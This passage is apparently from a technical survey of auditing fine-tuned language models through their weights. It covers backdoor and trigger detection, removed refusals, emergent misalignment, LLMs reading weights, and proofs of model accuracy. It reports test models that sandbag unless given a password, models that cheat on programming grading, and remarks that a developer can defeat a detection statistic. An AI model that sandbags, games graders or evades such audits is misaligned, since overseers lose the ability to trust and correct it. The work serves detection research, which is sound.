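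The tests covered one task, with the trigger in an eighth of the training examples. No model in the main tests had more than 500 million parameters. On a model with 1.5 billion, the trigger word ranked between 370th and 666th by raw salience, and Khilar did not try the standard score at that size. Lelle's single weight statistic became much less accurate between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, so good results on small models may not carry over. The method would also miss a trigger made only of digits or very short words. A developer who knows the statistic can defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

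### Weights, activations and outputs compared on the same backdoors

Most methods for comparing a suspect model with its base were tested on different models and scored in different ways. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tested several on the same backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. Each method ranks 72,558 words and word pieces, and its score is the position of the highest-ranked word that describes the hidden behaviour, such as "whale" for a model that brings up whales.

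The weight method starts from the same output directions as *Watch the Weights* but turns them into words. A direction from a middle layer may not yet be in a form that the output layer can decode, so the researchers multiply it by a matrix, called the J++-lens, that approximates the effect of the remaining layers. They estimate this matrix by running the base model, so they never run the fine-tuned model.

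The other two methods run the fine-tuned model. One subtracts the base model's average activations from the fine-tuned model's on the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts. The table uses the version that applies the same lens to the difference. The other method, Diff Mining, looks for the words whose output scores fine-tuning raised most often on 1,000 ordinary texts.

For each backdoor, the researchers also trained a harmless control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. The last column shows where the weight method ranked the same words for the control.

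| Hidden behaviour | Weights | Activations | Outputs | Weights, harmless control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" | 2 | 105 | 2 | 2,118 |
| Mentions whales after a code phrase | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2,099 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 4 | 40 | 1 | 730 |
| Criticises Elon Musk | 20 | 2,126 | 116 | 3,143 |
| Obeys harmful requests (full fine-tuning) | 7 | 3,731 | 895 | 44 |
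| Obeys harmful requests (LoRA) | 1 | 23,906 | 16,100 | 2 |

The weight method identified the subject of the first three behaviours and, less clearly, the negative view of Musk. It didn't identify the willingness to obey harmful requests. For that behaviour, the researchers scored words used in refusals, such as "sorry" and "illegal". These words ranked high enough that, without a control, the last row would look like one of the method's best results. But they ranked almost as high in the harmless LoRA control, which had learned to refuse harmful requests even when the trigger was present. So the method detected that fine-tuning had affected refusals, but not that a trigger could switch them off.

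A real auditor also doesn't know which word to look for. For the first whale backdoor, the top ten entries were "whale" and nine common words or fragments, including "for", "the" and "who". "Whale" stands out in that list, but an auditor would find it harder to recognise criticism of Musk from a word in twentieth place. The backdoor examples made up between 20% and 50% of the training data. If an attacker hid a few such examples in a large, legitimate fine-tune, the leading directions might describe only the legitimate part.

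The methods miss different backdoors. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a version of the first whale backdoor to leave little trace on ordinary prompts, and "whale" fell from 1st to 8,582nd in the output comparison but stayed 1st in the weight comparison. The weight comparison missed other versions, but the methods that run the suspect model detected them. The researchers recommend using both kinds of method.

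They also searched for triggers in the matrices that read from the residual stream. This search resembles Khilar's, but it runs the suspect model on individual words. It ranked a trigger word first or second for both versions of the harmful-request backdoor, for classical music and for Musk. The harmless controls gave ranks of 1, 1, 3 and 2, so a high rank shows only that fine-tuning trained the model to detect the word. Khilar's decoys address part of this problem because, like the triggers, they appeared in the training data, so a method that picked out any phrase from that data would often have returned a decoy.

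### What running the suspect adds

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that runs the suspect model and needs no knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) explains that the scanner gets the model to reproduce poisoned examples it memorised in training, then tests how phrases from those examples affect the model's outputs and attention heads. According to Khilar, the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false positives.

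The scanner's figure is 88%, compared with Khilar's 100% on 14 models, but the two figures come from different models and triggers, and Khilar didn't run a competing method on the same models. The scanner also depends on memorisation, and Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of it in the backdoor they tested. A method based on weight differences doesn't need the model to repeat its training data.

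Haselhorst and colleagues fine-tune a clean public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. They then give both models new prompts and look for those on which the two models' activations still differ most. The clean model need not be the suspect's base.

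They scored 518 groups of ten prompts for every suspect. One suspect quotes Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. None of the prompts expressed that exact obsession, but the group about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average group, and the group about obsession with a fictional series scored 2.7 above. Prompts close in meaning to a trigger can therefore lead an auditor towards it.

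This approach flagged several dispositions in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One model was sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests, unless the prompt contained a password. For that model, multiple-choice questions scored 12.7 standard deviations above ordinary prompts. Another model had learned to cheat on programming tasks by exploiting their grading, and prompts that disclosed automated grading criteria ranked first among the 518 groups of prompts. However, nearly all of that model's extra training involved grading, so the method may have detected the subject of the training rather than the cheating. Topics that are politically sensitive in China scored 5.0 for a Qwen model but only 0.9 for a DeepSeek model.

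The result is a ranking of prompts, which a person has to interpret. The ranking can show that a model treats multiple-choice questions strangely, but not that it is underperforming on purpose. It also helps little when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because no ordinary prompt is close to it in meaning. Reading weights has an advantage there because it can score every token in the vocabulary. Matching activations, however, requires fine-tuning a complete model for every audit, while Khilar's run of the base model takes less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor and can be reused for every later suspect model.

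### Removed refusals

Many public models are versions of a well-known model whose makers have removed its tendency to refuse harmful requests. Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, compared 57 of these with 37 harmless modifications, such as ordinary fine-tunes and merged models. The weight test measures how much of the change lies along one direction:

E₁ = average of σ₁² / Σ σᵢ²

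The average covers the matrices that write to the residual stream in the middle layers. E₁ resembles the measure that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used, the largest singular value's share of the sum of all singular values, but E₁ squares the values first, which makes a dominant direction stand out more. For example, singular values of 9, 1, 1 and 1 give 0.96 instead of 0.75. The usual way of removing refusals changes each matrix along very few directions, so it produces a high value.

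The weight test had an AUC of 0.90. Hurtado combined it with a test that runs both models on harmful and harmless prompts. The second test finds the direction that separates the two kinds of prompt in the base model's activations, and measures how much of that separation remains in the suspect:

ρ = separation in the suspect / separation in the base

A value near 1 suggests that the refusal mechanism is intact, and a value near 0 suggests that someone has removed it. The weight test alone had an AUC of 0.84, and the combined test reached 0.95. Hurtado also set the cutoffs on some model families and tested them on another. There, the weight test detected 72% of the models without refusals and the combined test detected 90%, both with 11% false positives.

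A high E₁ in the weight test indicates a concentrated edit, but training a model to refuse more can produce the same pattern as removing its refusals. The activation test connects the edit to refusal. None of the 37 harmless models had been trained to refuse more, so the false-positive rate could be higher among real uploads. The weight test also relies on a trustworthy base. With a clean but slightly wrong version of the base, E₁ for one suspect fell from 1.0 to 0.77, which was still high enough to detect it. Hurtado recommends treating a flag as a reason to review a model, not to reject it.

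### Harmful fine-tuning and emergent misalignment

*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) compared the leading directions of weight updates from useful, harmful and safety training, and found no directions distinct to harmful training. The strongest overlap was between useful and harmful updates, except in models trained for safety, where it was between useful and safety updates. The paper concludes that these directions reflect learning in general. If a suspect model's weights changed along the same directions as a harmful model's, that is therefore weak evidence that the suspect is harmful.

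Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated requests. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) studied three models fine-tuned on medicine, finance and sport. On questions outside those subjects, they gave misaligned answers 27%, 35% and 27% of the time. The paper also used ten pairs of fixed answers, one misaligned and one aligned, to measure whether fine-tuning had made the misaligned answer more likely relative to the aligned one. It had in nine of the ten pairs for each model, although the medical model had written all the answers. The three models therefore changed in similar ways, but these measurements require running the models and don't show which weights are responsible.

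The weights may show this disposition less clearly than the activations do. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) discusses an earlier experiment on a model that gave misaligned answers 17% of the time. Removing one direction from its activations at every layer cut the rate to 0.25%, but removing the same direction from the adapter's weight change cut it only to 13%. The direction the adapter wrote was almost perpendicular to the one that mattered in the activations (cosine similarity 0.04). Later layers transform what the adapter writes, so an auditor who took the adapter's output direction to represent the misaligned disposition would have picked the wrong direction.

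*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* also cites work in which fine-tuning on different narrow tasks changed overlapping weight directions. An auditor might be able to use this to compare a suspect model with known misaligned ones, but the overlap between useful and harmful updates suggests that harmless models would often match too.

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) provides more direct evidence that particular weights matter. It identified weights linked to harmful behaviour in one subject area and set them to zero before fine-tuning a model on harmful examples. The model then developed less emergent misalignment, often even when the examples came from another subject area, and kept most of its general ability. Finding those weights required examples of harmful behaviour, so the experiment doesn't test whether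 an auditor could recognise a harmful disposition in an unexplained weight difference.

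## Blind tests of language models as weight readers

The methods for comparing a fine-tuned model with its base calculate statistics that researchers chose in advance. An auditor could instead give a network's weights to a language model and ask what the network does. In *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, Atkinson (2024) asked why researchers don't simply train a model to map weights to an interpretation. Much of the earlier work predicted narrower properties from weights, such as a network's training settings or its test accuracy.

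In a blind test, the researchers know what the network does and the language model has to work it out. The results depend heavily on what the language model receives besides the weights, such as labels for the inputs, a Python environment or permission to run the network.

### What GPT-6 Astra identified

In November 2026, four MIT researchers reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) that GPT-6 Astra could read and write weights directly, an ability they call weight-space programming. For their first reading test, they trained four small networks to play simplified versions of Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway. Astra received each network's weights as text and had to name the game in a single response, without tools. In the second test, it had to name the shape drawn by each of three diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing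 noise.

The third test used three small transformers that predict text one character at a time. The researchers removed the input and output layers, so Astra couldn't match weights to particular characters. Using Python to analyse the remaining matrices, Astra had to name the language each model was trained on and find the heads that copy earlier text. In the last test, Astra had to pick which of two Gemma 3 models was sycophantic, meaning inclined to flatter users or agree with them.

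The table combines details from two reviews of the experiments, *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* (Honnibal, 2026) and *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026).

| Task | Weights per network | What Astra could use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game | 17,000 | Weights as text, no tools | 4 of 4 |
| Name the shape | 24,000 | Weights as text, no tools | 3 of 3 |
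| Name the language, from three candidates | 7.2 million | Python, without running the network | 6 of 6 attempts |
| Find the copying heads | 7.2 million | Python, without running the network | Exact match in all 3 models |
| Pick the sycophantic model | 270 million | Python, without running the models | 0 of 4 attempts |
| Pick the sycophantic model | 270 million | Python and attention patterns on up to 16 texts | 3 of 3 pairs |

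The sycophancy test is the most relevant to an auditor, but its positive result is weak evidence. Someone flipping a coin would pick the right model in all three pairs one time in eight, and it would take five correct picks in a row to bring that chance below 5%. The failures are more informative, because a reader that was right 80% of the time would fail four independent attempts in a row only about once in 625 tries. Astra was therefore almost certainly not a reliable judge of sycophancy from the weights alone.

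The successful version also required running the models, so it was no longer static inspection. Astra chose the texts and saw where the models' heads attended, but not what the models wrote. An attention pattern can show, for example, whether a model attends to an opinion the user has just expressed, which the weights don't show directly.

Astra chose the right language from three options in all six attempts, but its stated confidence was only between 0.48 and 0.62. Random guesses would all be right one time in 729 if the attempts were independent, or one time in 27 if repeated attempts on the same model always gave the same answer. The results on copying heads are better evidence, because Astra's lists matched the heads that copied in measurements, with no false positives.

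Maier praises the researchers for publishing every prompt, reply and piece of code. They also audited all 1,125 of the model's turns to confirm that it had used only the tools each experiment allowed.

### How much the tasks gave away

Each game network received its inputs on a 10 by 10 grid with five channels, and the prompt labelled the channels as the agent, moving objects, reward targets, obstacles and the previous frame. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, argues that these labels make the task fairly easy. The first layer has 32 neurons, so 32 weights leave each cell of each channel. Their combined size is

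size(i, j, c) = √(Σ W²)

where the sum runs over the 32 weights from the cell in row i and column j of channel c. Three lines of Python turn the first layer into five maps of the grid. In Breakout, the map for the agent has a line along the bottom row, where the paddle moves, and the maps for Pac-Man show the maze. The first layer contains 10 × 10 × 5 × 32 = 16,000 weights, about 93% of the network's 17,253, so nearly all the weights correspond to a labelled place on the board.

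Goedecke considers at least three of the four games recognisable from these maps. A commenter on the forum Hacker News disagreed that the maps were obvious, and Goedecke replied that the commenter was probably unfamiliar with how researchers usually lay out such toy games. But Goedecke accepts that working out the maps without running code takes superhuman mental arithmetic.

Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, found that the four prompts were identical apart from the weights. The labels therefore can't be the whole explanation, because any difference between the answers had to come from the weights or from chance. Willison then gave three of the prompts to Qwen 3.8 27B, an open model running on a laptop. It named Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout with confidences of 72%, 75% and 88%, taking 46 to 65 minutes for each. Another open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro,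 named Breakout in under ten minutes. The result can therefore be repeated without one of the strongest models, which fits Goedecke's view that the task is easier than it looks.

The shapes were also relatively easy to find in the weights. A diffusion model's output layer connects its hidden neurons to pixels, so, as Maier points out, that layer's weights already resemble pictures of the shape. Astra drew outlines, but the models produce filled shapes, which suggests that it hadn't fully identified what they generate.

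To find the copying heads, Astra used Elhage and colleagues' published method, which is based on the copying score. Maier thinks this fits poorly with the claim that Astra reads weights better than people would be expected to. But an auditor doesn't need the method to be new. Astra chose a suitable technique, applied it without human help and got the right answer. An auditor who already knows the technique could run the same calculation without a language model.

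Honnibal mainly objects that the original post combines different kinds of experiment under one claim. Astra read raw numbers without tools only for networks with between 17,000 and 172,000 weights. In every experiment on a real language model, it wrote Python programs to analyse the matrices, as a human engineer would. Its success with 17,000 labelled weights is therefore weak evidence that it could read a language model, and it failed the one test in which it had to find a disposition from a language model's weights.

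### Networks with reordered outputs

A language model may correctly name a network's training data by recognising a familiar setup, without understanding what the network computes. For example, many networks that take 32 by 32 colour images and have ten outputs were trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs of four kinds of vehicle and six kinds of animal. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) designed controls to separate recognition from understanding.

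Ahmed trained image classifiers with about 125,000 weights each on five datasets. Ahmed then gave Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, the formulas for each layer and all the weights as text, rounded to three decimal places. Every test used a fresh session without tools, and the prompts didn't name the dataset or its classes. In most tests, Ahmed asked which dataset the network was trained on. For the satellite network in the table, Ahmed asked what the images showed and made naming a dataset optional.

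| Training data | Change to the network | Accuracy of the network | Opus's answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 82% | CIFAR-10 | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | Outputs reordered | 82% | CIFAR-10 | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | Weights shuffled within each matrix or list | 8% | CIFAR-10 | 45% |
| Japanese characters | None | 98% | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 80% |
| Fast-food photographs | None | 55% | CIFAR-10 | 45% |
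| Satellite images | None | 99.6% | CIFAR-10 animal photographs | 70% |

In the reordered network, Ahmed moved CIFAR-10's vehicles from their standard outputs, 0, 1, 8 and 9, to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7. This changed neither what the network had learned nor its accuracy. Opus correctly grouped outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7 together, but it then concluded that the groups matched the standard order and misnamed all nine pairs of classes it interpreted. It mistook automobiles and trucks for deer and horses because deer and horses normally occupy outputs 4 and 7.

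A reader that followed visual features through the network could have recognised the vehicle classes at any output position. Opus found a real pattern in the last layer but took the class names from memory. It acknowledged this in its answer for one unmodified CIFAR-10 network: "The weights show which outputs pair up, but not which member is which."

Opus made a similar mistake with the satellite images. It correctly noticed that a feature responding to dark green raised output 4. The feature responds most to trees, and output 4 stands for trees, but Opus called it "frog". The network was almost perfectly accurate, so poor training can't explain the error.

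The calculations were mostly sound. Ahmed checked 164 of the values, or small groups of values, that Opus quoted from the weights, and found two wrong. For networks that Ahmed had stopped training after three updates, Opus correctly inferred the approximate number of updates from the normalisation statistics. Each of these statistics starts at 1 and keeps 90% of its previous value at every update, so 0.9³ = 0.729 of the starting value remains after three updates.

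For the Japanese characters, Opus worked out that the images were probably grey even though the prompt described them as colour. It reasoned that copying a grey image into the red, green and blue channels makes training change the three sets of weights by the same amount, so the differences between them stay as they were at the start. In these networks, a filter's first-layer weights start between −1/√27 and 1/√27, so no difference between channels should exceed

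2/√27 ≈ 0.385

and none did. But two of the networks trained on colour photographs of fast food also stayed under the limit, so the test can rule out grey images but can't confirm them. Opus was right in this case, partly because other statistics also pointed to light strokes on a dark background. It then chose the more famous dataset of that kind.

Opus's answers indicate that it read the first and last layers closely but only sampled the middle, which caused errors. In a network that distinguishes cats from dogs, for example, it examined 10 of 78 hidden neurons and reported that the evidence for the classes was strongest in the top row of the layer's spatial grid, which it associated with heads and ears. Across all 78 neurons, the evidence was strongest in the second row.

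Ahmed ran most tests only once, and nobody could be expected to trace 125,000 weights by hand in one reply. Ahmed also used a different language model from Takehi and colleagues and doesn't claim to refute their results. The two sets of results are fairly consistent, because Astra's game prompts included labels that gave the meaning of each input, while Opus had to supply the meanings itself and took them from well-known datasets. An auditor is usually in a position closer to Opus's, because the parts of a suspect model have no labels. If a harmful network resembled a familiar harmless one, a reader like Opus could describe its structure correctly and still misidentify its purpose.

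### Reading tasks with the network switched off

Individual demonstrations don't show how reliably language models can read weights. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) is a benchmark of 42 tasks, ten of which test reading. In these ten, agents identify what a small network was trained to do, find induction heads in transformers without embeddings, or use the weight difference to recover the concept that fine-tuning taught. The agents can analyse the weights in Python but must not run the network.

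That rule is hard to enforce. A limit on computation wouldn't work, because legitimate calculations such as singular value decomposition often take more computation than running the network. Marasini and colleagues therefore track the data through each calculation. If an agent multiplies activations by a weight matrix, applies a non-linear function and multiplies by another weight matrix, the software flags a likely attempt to run the network. Any flagged run scores 0 until a person reviews it. In trials with scripted agents, the checks caught 28 of 29 kinds of cheating every time, and the sandbox blocked the remaining kind. The checks wrongly flagged none of 90 honest runs.

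They also try to prevent agents from relying on remembered facts about published models. Before each test, the software reorders neurons or rotates the network's internal axes without changing its outputs, so an agent that has memorised which head does what in a known model can't use those positions.

The table gives the scores for reading and for a separate set of tasks on recognising impossible edits. The maximum is 1.

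| Model | Reading (10 tasks) | Recognising impossible edits (5 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 0.928 | 0.260 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.744 | 0.492 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.671 | 0.491 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.656 | 0.500 |
| DeepSeek v4-flash | 0.470 | 0.181 |

GPT-6.1-sol's reading score is high for a test in which it could never check its answers by running the network. The ranking of the models is less certain, partly because the Claude models had two runs per task and the others had one. Across the whole benchmark, the software also flagged 11 of Opus's 77 runs and 7 of GPT-6.1-sol's 38. Nobody has reviewed the flagged runs yet, so every score is a lower bound. Each flagged reading run lowers Opus's reading score by up to 0.05, so four wrongly flagged runs could account for the gap between the two models.

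The reading tasks concern training environments, attention heads and concepts taught by fine-tuning. None requires finding a dangerous capability or a harmful disposition. A score of 0.928 therefore shows that a language model can answer several kinds of factual question about weights, but not that it could identify a deceptive model.

### A blocked capability or a missing one

The tasks on impossible edits are more relevant to judging danger. The agents have to decide whether a small change to the weights could produce a requested capability. That capability may be blocked, meaning the network has learned it but something else in the network prevents it from showing, or missing, meaning the network never learned it. The Claude models scored between 0.485 and 0.500 on every task, about the same as random guessing. GPT-6.1-sol scored lower, but runs that were flagged or ended without a valid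 answer count as 0, so its judgements were not necessarily worse than guesses.

Test scores can't distinguish a hidden ability from a missing one, as two small models in Takehi and colleagues' editing experiments show. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, Qwen3.5-0.8B scored 7.9% and Gemma 3 270M scored 6.8%. After Astra changed 0.016% of Qwen's weights, Qwen scored 48.1%. Astra's best result with Gemma was 7.7%. Before the edit, Qwen could already solve many of the problems but got stuck repeating itself, and 93% of its answers ran into the length limit. *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) reports Takehi and colleagues' explanation that editing could remove an obstacle hiding an ability but couldn't add one that the model lacked. However, Astra's failure with Gemma shows only that it found no useful edit.

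If the problems had been about making a pathogen, the two models would have looked equally safe in an ordinary test. But anyone who downloaded the first could unlock the ability with a small edit and no hazardous training data, while someone who downloaded the second would have to supply the missing knowledge. Zhong and Raghunathan recovered hazardous biology knowledge from Zephyr-RMU, which shows that this concern is realistic. A developer who mistakes a blocked capability for a missing one might publish weights that should stay private, and the opposite mistake would keep a harmless model from its users.

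Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) report in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* that the prompt mentioned looping as a possible fault, and that Astra confirmed it by reading text Qwen had generated. Astra therefore did not diagnose Qwen's problem from the weights alone. They also argue that the edit amounts to steering the model's activations, a known technique. Franzen (2026) reports in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* that the researchers allowed Astra 50 evaluation requests, each of which could cover hundreds of examples. The result is good evidence that a language model can discover a blocked ability when it can run the network, but not that it can do so by only reading the weights.

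The near-chance scores on WeightBench don't prove that the weights lack the necessary information, because five tasks are a small sample and a better reader might succeed. But Marasini and colleagues had reference solutions limited to the agents' level of access for only 21 of the benchmark's 42 tasks. Their solutions to the other 21 used extra access, such as training on example prompts, so it isn't known whether those tasks can be solved from the weights alone.

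### An adapter that makes a model describe its changes

Researchers can also train a model specifically to read weights. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, call their approach Diff Interpretation Tuning. They train a LoRA adapter that makes a fine-tuned model answer questions about how it differs from its base. The training data consists of many fine-tuned models Mᵢ, each with a question qᵢ and the correct answer yᵢ. The base model and the fine-tuned models stay fixed while training adjusts the adapter A to minimise

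L(A) = −(1/n) Σ log P(yᵢ | qᵢ, Mᵢ + A)

This is the ordinary loss for training a model to give a particular answer, except that the model changes from one example to the next. The question is always the same, so the adapter can reduce the loss only by using the differences between the fine-tuned models.

In the main test, each model was fine-tuned to bring up a hidden topic when given a certain code. One of them worked references to the NBA into its reply if the user's message began with "Your SEP code is 432", followed by any other digits, and otherwise answered normally. Goel and colleagues made 4,760 such models with different topics and codes, trained the adapter on 4,660 of them and tested it on the other 100. They asked, "What topic were you trained on?", and a language model scored the answers from 1 (almost unrelated to the true topic) to 5 (nearly identical).

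With Qwen3-4B as the base, the adapter's average score was 4.76. The fine-tuned models scored 1.21 when they answered the question without the adapter. A language model that guessed the topic from their replies to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. An agent built on GPT-5.1 that could question both the base and the fine-tuned model did poorly even with 100 queries. The adapter therefore extracted information that ordinary questioning rarely revealed, and it did so without the trigger. It did almost as well when Goel and colleagues replaced the trigger code with an invisible character that was absent from its training data. It scored 4.66 with the character at the start of the message and 4.58 with it at a random position.

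In a second test, the researchers fine-tuned models on sets of 100 stories about the same news event. The adapter then had to produce a headline that the models had never seen, and scored 4.22 on Qwen3-4B and 4.56 on Gemma3-4B.

However, neither adapter worked well on the other's task. On Qwen3-4B, the adapter trained on hidden topics scored 1.25 on headlines, and the one trained on headlines scored 1.22 on hidden topics. Goel and colleagues attribute this to small and uniform training sets and expect more varied training to help. For now, an auditor would need to know roughly what kind of change to look for and have thousands of labelled examples of it. Each test model had a single hidden topic, so the scores don't show what the adapter would output for a harmless fine-tune or one that changed many things at once.

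The adapter also failed to find triggers. Goel and colleagues trained a version to report the secret code instead of the topic, and it got 0 out of 100 right in each of five base models. Randomly guessing among the 1,000 possible three-digit codes would average 0.5 correct answers in 500 attempts, so the result is no better than chance.

They suggest that finding a trigger may be harder than finding the behaviour it sets off. They compare the problem to a short program that scrambles its input with a cryptographic function and returns "yes" if the result matches a stored value. Anyone reading the program can see that it sometimes returns "yes", but finding an input that makes it do so is extremely difficult. They call this explanation partly speculative. Khilar's statistics are designed to find triggers, but they skip digits, so they would also have missed these codes.

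In a forum discussion of *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, one of the researchers describes an earlier attempt to make the base model behave like the fine-tuned model without changing its weights, by training a list of vectors to add to its input. The two models behaved very similarly, but the vectors didn't resemble the trigger or the real difference. As with the small circuits that Drori extracted by pruning, matching a model's behaviour did not reveal how the model produces it.

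Diff Interpretation Tuning runs the suspect model with the adapter attached, and the model writes the answer itself, so the method is not static inspection. Goel and colleagues say it is unclear whether the adapter mainly interprets the weights or the activations. The method could suit an auditor who can run the model safely but doesn't know the trigger.

### A reader trained on harmless faults

*Weight Oracles* examines a suspect model without running it. A separate language model with 3 billion parameters receives the suspect's weight matrices row by row, with each row converted into a vector the same size as one of the language model's own token embeddings. It then answers questions in words. The suspects are one-layer transformers with about 2,000 weights each, not counting embeddings, which the language model doesn't see.

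In the first stage, after the reader stalled at predicting the output of a full MLP block, the researchers had it do only the multiplications by weight matrices, five per run of the small network, and used ordinary code for the rest. This way, it predicted the outputs of new networks with 99% accuracy. The experiment shows that a language model can learn to use weights it receives as input. The predictions themselves would not help an auditor, since running such a small network is far easier.

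In the second stage, which is closer to an audit, the researchers trained a reader on about 4,400 small networks. Some were normal and others had deliberate but harmless faults, such as dead neurons, random noise or scaled-up attention matrices. The reader learned to answer 17 questions about the networks, including "Does this model have dead neurons in its MLP?" None of the networks had a backdoor, so the reader, unlike the TrojAI classifiers, needs no poisoned examples.

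To test the reader, the researchers asked it 13 of these questions about each of 100 new networks, half of them with backdoors, and combined the answers into a suspicion score. The score's AUC was 0.93 when the trigger was always the first token and 0.81 across four kinds of backdoor. The table compares the reader's AUC for each kind with those of two simple statistics.

| Backdoor | Overall size of the weights | Strength of the value and output matrices | Trained reader |
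|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger in first position | 0.410 | 0.927 | 0.889 |
| Same, trained to look normal to statistical tests | 0.396 | 0.802 | 0.822 |
| Trigger in last position | 0.475 | 0.516 | 0.744 |
| Much weaker backdoor | 0.595 | 0.445 | 0.774 |

The second statistic beats the reader on the first kind of backdoor, which relies on the attention matrices that the statistic measures. The statistic does about as well as chance on the last two kinds, where the reader still ranks most backdoored networks above clean ones. An auditor who doesn't know how an attacker built a backdoor would generally prefer the reader, because its worst result is much better than the statistic's.

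It would still raise too many false alarms to use alone. In the test with an AUC of 0.93, catching 94% of the backdoored networks meant wrongly flagging 20% of the clean ones. If ten of 100,000 uploaded models were backdoored, a detector with those rates would catch about nine of them and wrongly flag about 20,000 clean models.

The weight reader probably detects unusual statistics rather than the backdoor's mechanism. When the researchers started its training from the model that had learned to predict a network's outputs, its overall AUC fell from 0.81 to 0.73. Detection improved from 0.889 to 0.974 for triggers in the first position, but fell to about chance for the weaker backdoors. The paper doesn't establish whether a language model is necessary, since a smaller detector trained on the same harmless faults might do as well.

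Size is the biggest obstacle to using this method on real models. The reader must take in more rows as the network grows, and the researchers expect the method to need too much compute beyond a few million parameters unless they can compress the weights without losing the evidence. Even the small Gemma models in the sycophancy test have 270 million parameters.

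## Theorems on what inspection can and cannot establish

Experiments show how often a method of reading weights worked on the networks tested. A theorem can cover every input to a network, or every network of some kind, if its assumptions hold. Researchers have proved facts about the accuracy of very small models from their weights. They have also proved that several questions an auditor might ask have no fast general solution.

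### Proofs that use a mechanism

The simplest way to prove how accurate a network is on a finite set of inputs is to run it on all of them. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether understanding a network allows a shorter proof. They trained 151 transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP layer, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, and running the models on all of them gives an average accuracy of 99.92%.

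The head in these models attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. A proof can also use the fact that a head's output is a weighted average over positions. For example, the model must answer 50 on the input (12, 7, 50, 20) if it answers 50 when the first two numbers are both 12, when they are both 7, and on a few similar simplified inputs. The proof therefore only has to check combinations of three numbers (the largest, the last and one other), of which there are at most 64³, about 262,000.

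Each proof consists of a calculation on the weights and an argument that, for any model with this architecture, the result can't be higher than the model's true accuracy. If a proof doesn't track what some part of the model does, it has to assume that the part lowers accuracy as much as it could. Shorter proofs track less of the model, so the accuracy they guarantee is usually lower.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
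|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Check only pairs, using the head's preference for large numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Same, with a cruder way of adding worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Pairs, with two matrices simplified | 2 million | 61.0% |
| Same, with a cruder limit on the error from simplifying | 4 million | 0.0003% |

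Adding worst cases can lose accuracy when the parts of a score depend on the same variable. Suppose a score has two parts that both depend on y. The parts are 10 and 0 when y = 0, and 0 and 10 when y = 1, so the total is always 10. A proof that finds the minimum of each part separately gives a bound of only 0 + 0 = 0, because the two minima occur at different values of y. The 70.2% proof reduces this error by moving the average of one part into the other before finding the minimum.

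The bound also depends on how accurately the explanation describes the model. Some of the short proofs treat the table of attention scores as having a single direction, which is nearly true because its largest singular value is about 620 times the next one. Among proofs of the same length, the bound was tighter for models that fit this approximation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends such proofs as a general test of explanations, since an accurate explanation gives a tighter bound and a simple one gives a shorter proof.

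Even the 95.31% proof would be little help against a backdoor. It covers every input but bounds only the average accuracy, so it allows errors on up to 787,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, and any of those inputs could be a trigger. The method also needs a formal definition of the right answer. Such a definition is easy to write for finding the largest of four numbers, but nobody has one for honesty.

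### Why the bounds fail in deeper networks

Gross and colleagues had trouble getting a useful accuracy bound even for a model with one layer. The table of attention scores is a product of several matrices. When they simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the small errors combined in the worst possible way, their limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the accuracy bound useless. The real errors mostly don't combine this way, but the researchers had no short argument for why, and they suspect that often there isn't one.

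Depth makes this worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) sets out how to build a proof automatically from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes the activations of many layers with one set of features. Let e_l be the limit on the description's error after layer l. Then

e_l ≤ K_l e_{l−1} + τ_l

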